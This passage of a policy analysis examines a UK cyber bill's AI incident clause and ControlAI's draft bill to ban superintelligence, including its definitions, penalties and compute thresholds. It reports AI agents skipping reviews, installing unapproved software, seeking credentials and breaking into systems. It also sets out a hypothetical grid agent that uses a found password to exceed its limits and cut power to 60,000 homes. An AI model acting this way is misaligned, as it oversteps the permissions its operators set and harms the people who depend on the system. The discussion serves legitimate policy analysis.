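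The clause does less about near misses. When HelmGuard started monitoring its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed outside software without approval. One tried to fetch secret credentials from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, so a person checking only the first few steps would have missed them. None caused an incident, so a company in this position could choose not to report them.

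The government had said on 12 October that it would look at identifying and reporting near misses. Spencer's amendment would have covered some of them, at least where the type of failure was new to the sector. A company with hundreds of agents might record small departures from instructions every day, so a duty to report would need some test of seriousness, such as whether the agent had tried to use a password it had not been given.

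### What ministers could require

According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. The regulations will have to settle what an AI agent is, which companies must answer the government's questions, and how quickly.

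Peers and MPs therefore had to judge the power before they could see most of the rules. The Lords committee that examines powers delegated to ministers had reported on the bill in July, three months before the government tabled the clause.

Accounts of the clause mention no compute figure and no definition of frontier AI. A power to investigate incidents needs neither, because investigators can examine how an agent escaped control without first classifying the model behind it. Ministers could limit the regulations to agents built on large models, but then investigations under them would not cover accidents with small ones.

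Smith says politicians could impose sanctions on developers that don't comply. The bill as introduced allows a penalty of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for serious breaches of its other duties. If the same maximum applied here, a developer with a turnover of £20 billion could face a penalty of £800 million. The government might struggle to collect this from a company with no British office or assets, and a developer that gives its model away may have hardly any turnover.

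In October, ministers also proposed restricting international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). British officials could then tell American officials what they had learned about a model that failed in a British hospital. The group excludes Japan and South Korea, where other companies may use the same model.

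### How far the clause reaches

Smith reads the clause as a power over AI companies anywhere in the world. In her account, ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect the companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their models. Miller describes a power to collect information after an incident. Both accounts could be right, because Smith mostly describes whom ministers could act against and Miller describes when. A power that begins only after an incident could still extend to a foreign developer.

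The government's stated purpose partly supports Smith on this point. An operator can hand over a record of what an agent did but usually cannot explain why, because the developer holds the training data and internal test results. If ministers could question only British operators, and not the mostly foreign developers, they would often find out what had happened but be unable to stop it from happening again.

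Her broader claim, that the state could now regulate AI as a technology, is harder to reconcile with the trigger. If ministers can act only after an agent has caused an incident, they cannot inspect a lab just because it has trained a very capable model. The clause would not have helped AISI in September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, because the release was not an incident. The clause also would not require anyone to tell the government about a training run.

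Smith also argues that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. This depends on the rules for designating suppliers, which were in the bill before the AI clause. A critical supplier would have continuing security duties, whereas the AI clause applies after a particular incident.

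As introduced, clause 12 of the bill lets a regulator designate a company that supplies an essential or digital service directly and relies on computer systems to do so. A failure of those systems must also be able to disrupt the service enough to significantly affect the economy or daily life. In September, peers tabled amendment 15A to extend the clause beyond "immediate contractual suppliers", according to UK Parliament, so they evidently thought it covered only those suppliers.

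### A small model in an electricity network

The 3.8-billion-parameter model discussed earlier took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Its developer, a small foreign company, publishes the weights for anyone to download.

A British company that runs an electricity network for two million customers downloads the model. It fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own maintenance records, which takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 10^9 ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about one three-thousandth of the original training. The company then uses the model as an agent that reads fault alarms and reroutes power within fixed limits. One night a sensor fails and sends false readings. The agent finds an engineer's password in an old maintenance file, uses it to exceed its limits, and cuts off 60,000 homes.

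Under a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, neither company would have had any duties. The Bletchley definition would also exclude such a weak model.

The cyber bill covers the network company because of the number of customers it serves. The company would have to report the incident within 24 hours, whatever the cause. The agent went past a limit its operator had set, so there is a strong case that the company lost control of it and that the AI clause applies. The government could then ask for the agent's instructions, the record of its actions, and an explanation of how the agent could read a file containing a password.

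The developer's position is less certain. Investigators would want to know whether the fault came from the original training or from the company's fine-tuning, and only the developer could supply the evidence about the original training. It is unclear from Miller's account of the clause whether ministers could demand that evidence, but under Smith's they could, and they could also make the developer test the model. The developer might not know that a British electricity company was using its model.

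The critical supplier route looks weak here. The developer has no contract with the network company, and once the company has downloaded the weights, the model no longer depends on the developer's systems. If the developer went bankrupt, the agent would keep working. The result changes if the company obtains the same model in a different way:

| How the network company gets the model | Who supplies it directly | Could a regulator designate the developer? |
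|---|---|---|
| Downloads the weights and runs them itself | Perhaps nobody | Probably not |
| Buys an agent that a software firm built on the weights | The software firm | Probably not, unless Parliament extends the power beyond direct suppliers |
| Pays the developer for access over the internet | The developer | Yes, if a failure of its systems could seriously disrupt the power supply |

The model's training compute and capabilities are the same in all three cases. A developer's duties as a supplier would depend on how it distributes the model and how much its customers rely on it. This makes sense in a law about keeping the power on, since a company that can interrupt the supply is worth regulating even if its technology is primitive. But a developer could reduce its responsibility by publishing the weights, and it could not then fix faults in copies that others had already downloaded.

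### Incidents outside the supply chain

OpenAI was testing its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face, and training a model when that model hacked the Australian website. The summer's attacks therefore did not involve a supplier's product failing while a customer was using it. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a British hospital, no regulator could designate the developer as a critical supplier on the basis of that attack, because the developer would have supplied nothing to the hospital.

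The AI clause could cover such a case if the regulations apply to any company whose agent caused the incident. If they apply only to operators and their suppliers, the hospital would have to explain an attack by an agent it had never used. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute feared a similar outcome before the government published the clause.

Even the wider version would apply only after the damage was done. The hospital knows that the NIS Regulations cover it and that it must report an attack, so it can prepare. But an American developer with no British customers might learn that British law applied to it only after its agent had broken into a hospital's computers.

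## The private member's bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who proposed emergency shutdown powers for the cyber bill, introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), a term that usually means AI much more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. His bill is meant to stop ASI from being built, whereas the cyber bill's AI clause applies only after an agent has caused an incident. ControlAI, the campaign group that had earlier proposed licences for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, drafted the ASI bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

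ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a complete draft of 42 sections, but MPs might debate a different text. A member can introduce a private member's bill with only its titles, and Parliament's calendar gives this one a slightly shorter name than ControlAI does. However, the draft's central definition matches, almost word for word, the one in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Pinsent Masons' report on Sobel's introduction of the bill.

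### Superintelligence defined by damage

The draft defines an ASI system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition is based on capability and does not specify a test score or an amount of compute.

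Two weeks later in Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sobel's shutdown amendment had defined superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and "upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

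The September bill drops the requirements of autonomy and international effect. Despite the bill's title, a system need not be more intelligent than a person to be covered. A program that can only break into computers would qualify if it could disable enough of the government's networks. Outperforming every living mathematician would not be enough by itself. The definition might also cover an adaptable hacking tool directed by foreign soldiers.

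Whether a system counts as an ASI system depends partly on the authorities' own defences. A system that could disable government networks might stop being an ASI system if the government repaired those networks, and could become one again if the defences were neglected. The Bletchley definition has a similar weakness, because a model's status under it changes when competitors improve.

A court might struggle to apply the wording to the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. AI tools that helped take the department's services offline arguably made part of the government ineffective. A prosecutor would still have to prove serious damage to national security and show that the tools had this capability, which is hard to separate from the skill of the criminals using them.

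### Dangerous skills and automated research

Prosecutors could rarely rely on that definition alone, because nobody is known to have built such a system. Most of the draft's practical effect would come from its rules on "precursors", which are computing power, certain dangerous skills, and the automation of AI research.

Ministers would have to list four skills in regulations:

- Attacking computer systems, meaning gaining unauthorised access to them.
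- Manipulating people into acts that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm or endanger the public. The draft excludes conduct that the right to free expression protects.
- Acquiring enough money or credit to obtain infrastructure, staff or other resources.
- Developing high-risk technology, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and vehicles or robots that can cause physical harm.

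A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently". A person may be involved, but only nominally or by following the system's directions. A chatbot that explains a known software flaw to a hacker would not meet this condition, but an agent that finds the flaw and uses it to break in probably would.

Ministers would also have to prescribe precautions that AI developers must take to avoid "material improvements" in these skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, for instance, and avoid rewarding dangerous behaviour during training. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity.

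The draft does not give a baseline for that increase. An expert could compare a new model with the developer's previous one, with the best model on the market, or with itself earlier in training. If the baseline is the same model at the start of training, almost any model that learns to write working code might show a material improvement in hacking, because it began with no skills. If the baseline is the best model on the market, a company could make its model far more dangerous without breaching the rule, as long as a rival's model was ahead.

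This ambiguity could expose developers to severe penalties, because the draft treats work designed to materially improve a listed skill as work to facilitate ASI, even if the developer is nowhere near building ASI. An individual who intentionally or recklessly facilitates ASI could face up to life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the court would have to order the forfeiture of relevant models.

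Deliberately automating AI research would carry the same penalties. The ban covers systems that shape the aims, designs or methods of AI research without a person's approval "in advance of each material stage". A company could stay within the law by having an engineer approve each stage. Unlike the draft's provisions on skills, this ban does not exclude nominal approval.

### Computing power without a number

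Computing power is the only precursor resource named in the draft. Ministers must specify it in regulations and may add others. The draft defines computing power as the capacity of chips built mainly for AI work, so the term refers to hardware rather than the operations used to train a particular model.

The Home Secretary would be the responsible minister and could designate companies that supply or control this hardware in Britain, giving priority to those with a large share of the national total. A designated company would have to record who uses its chips, how many they use and, as far as it knows, why. It would also have to report at regular intervals its total capacity and each customer whose share exceeds a threshold set by ministers.

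That proportion is a threshold, but a relative one. Suppose ministers set it at 10%, and two designated companies have 100,000 and 500 chips. At 35% utilisation, with each chip performing 10^15 operations a second:

- A customer using 9,000 of the 100,000 chips for 90 days could train a model with about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than twice the European threshold, but the customer's 9% share would not appear in the regular return.
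- A customer using 51 of the 500 chips for 90 days could reach only about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but the company would have to report it.

Ministers could prescribe different proportions for companies of different sizes. They could also ask to see the larger company's full customer records, but an official would first need a reason to ask.

The draft gives no figure for training compute. Ministers could introduce one in their regulations on precautions, which may include "thresholds or indicators" that count as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement. Ministers must also keep the burden of the precautions proportionate to the risk, and could do this by exempting models trained with less than, say, 10^25 FLOP from the more burdensome ones. The regulations would take effect unless either House objected.

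### Judging a model before it exists

Suppose the developer of the 90-day run on 100,000 chips plans to carry it out in Britain, and an official must decide beforehand whether the ban applies. The run would use 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, but the draft attaches no legal consequence to that figure.

The official could start with the definition of ASI and use tests of the developer's previous model to forecast what the finished model will be able to do. One such forecast is the estimate that a successor will complete cyber tasks about three times as long as those its predecessor can complete. The official would then need a plausible account of how a model with that ability could overcome the police or the armed forces, and an assessment of their defences, which is probably secret. Each step is uncertain, and a prosecutor might be unable to show a jury the evidence about those defences.

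Recklessness would be easier to prove. The official would have to show a substantial risk that the work could lead to or facilitate ASI, and that the developer had ignored that risk when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. A court would look at how foreseeable the risk was and whether the developer had disregarded warnings or test results. The law would presume a substantial risk once the work had produced a material improvement in a listed skill, but there would be no improvement to measure before training.

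The precautions are the part of the draft that an official could best apply in advance, because the developer would have records of how it screened its data and which tasks it intended to reward. If it planned to reward the model for breaking into test networks, the official would have strong evidence however little compute the run needed. Unlike a compute threshold, this test covers how a developer trains a model.

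Once the official had grounds, inspectors could enter the premises and test existing systems without showing the developer the results. Ministers could also suspend the run if they reasonably believed that the developer was likely to break the law and that the work posed a material risk of contributing to ASI. If a listed skill in an existing system was approaching a dangerous level, they could order the developer to stop for up to six months, even if it had broken no rules.

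However, an official might not hear about the run in time, because the draft does not require developers to report their training plans. The chip supplier's records would help only if they showed both how much hardware the customer used and for how long.

### Why ControlAI dropped its licence

ControlAI's earlier plan would have been much easier to apply to this run. The developer would have compared 2.7 × 10^26 with the threshold of 10^25 and applied for a licence. Under the bill, it would need legal advice on what counts as a meaningful improvement.

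ControlAI's page about the draft presents the bill as a first step towards an international agreement and does not explain the change. ControlAI most likely made it because it now wants a prohibition. A licensing system needs a threshold so that companies know when to apply, but an outright ban involves no applications. The draft drops the licence but keeps a version of the earlier plan's ban on building systems that improve other AI systems.

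The new approach could cover models that a compute threshold misses. DeepSeek-R1, for example, would have needed no training licence under the earlier plan, but the draft's precautions would have applied if its developer had trained it in Britain. The precautions would also apply to every other AI developer in the country, because the draft's definition of an AI system covers almost any software that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Labour's manifesto, by contrast, had promised rules for a handful of companies.

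### Objections and Sobel's replies

The draft could stop useful work. A security company might train an agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that the clients can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Good intentions are no defence under the draft, and its only exception for authorised access is the word "unauthorised". The company would depend on a court reading that word to exclude an agent that could break into other networks just as easily.

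Supporters can reasonably cite the 14-day rule on human embryos as a precedent for regulating a system nobody has built. Parliament banned keeping embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days in 1990, long before scientists could grow one for that long. That rule is easy to follow because it sets a limit in days, but ControlAI's draft contains no comparably simple limit. Peers had already discussed pausing superintelligence in January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers about an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

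There is also a practical argument for acting early. According to the Society for Computers and Law, the Commons business committee heard that developers cannot reliably recall some models once others have copied them.

The most serious objection is that the ban would not affect most developers, because work done wholly abroad would not be an offence. The draft covers work if a substantial part of its technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain, so it might apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, even when the chips are in America. The company could respond by moving the relevant staff.

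Ministers made a similar objection to Sobel's shutdown powers. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent others from developing or misusing such systems elsewhere.

Sobel concedes in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, that the bill may not produce an international agreement on its own, but he argues that it would force the government to confront the threat. The draft bill would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban, hold a ministerial meeting at least every six months and report to Parliament each year. Sobel also wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency, though the compact Burnham has since proposed would not ban superintelligence.

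Sobel says superintelligence would endanger the rest of the world as much as the country that built it. A ban limited to Britain would therefore give British people little protection, and most of the bill's value would come from its diplomacy. A duty to seek an agreement is weak, since ministers could comply by holding meetings without persuading anyone. The American bill would help Sobel's cause more than any British statute, but it is unlikely to pass Congress.

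Sobel has also presented regulation as a way to keep Labour's election promise. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) sets out his argument that binding rules should steer companies away from systems they cannot control. The ban would go further than the manifesto, which did not mention banning any models.

### Support in Parliament and the second reading

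The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. It did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The AI clause that ministers added to the cyber bill six weeks later may be one of these measures. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but the government did not change its position. Over the summer, Sobel had counted more than 125 parliamentarians who supported ControlAI's general call for binding rules, so a ban may have less support than regulation.

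A law firm's commentary on Mondaq called the bill arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in Britain so far. That assessment was generous even in September, since the same article expected the bill to make little progress without government support.

MPs were due to debate the bill at second reading on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it twelfth of 28 private members' bills for that day. It is not clear what happened to the bill, but MPs rarely have time to debate more than the first few. Bills they have not reached by the end of the sitting can go forward only if nobody objects.

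A single member can block a bill at that point by calling out "Object". On 11 July 2025, members did this to a series of bills, and their sponsors had to accept later dates (Parallel Parliament, 2025). One of these bills was on the Bank of England's inflation targets, and a bill with the same name was two places ahead of Sobel's on the November list.

If the same thing happened to Sobel's bill, he could keep naming new Fridays until the session ends. He would probably have about a year, because Mondaq does not expect the next King's Speech before late 2027.
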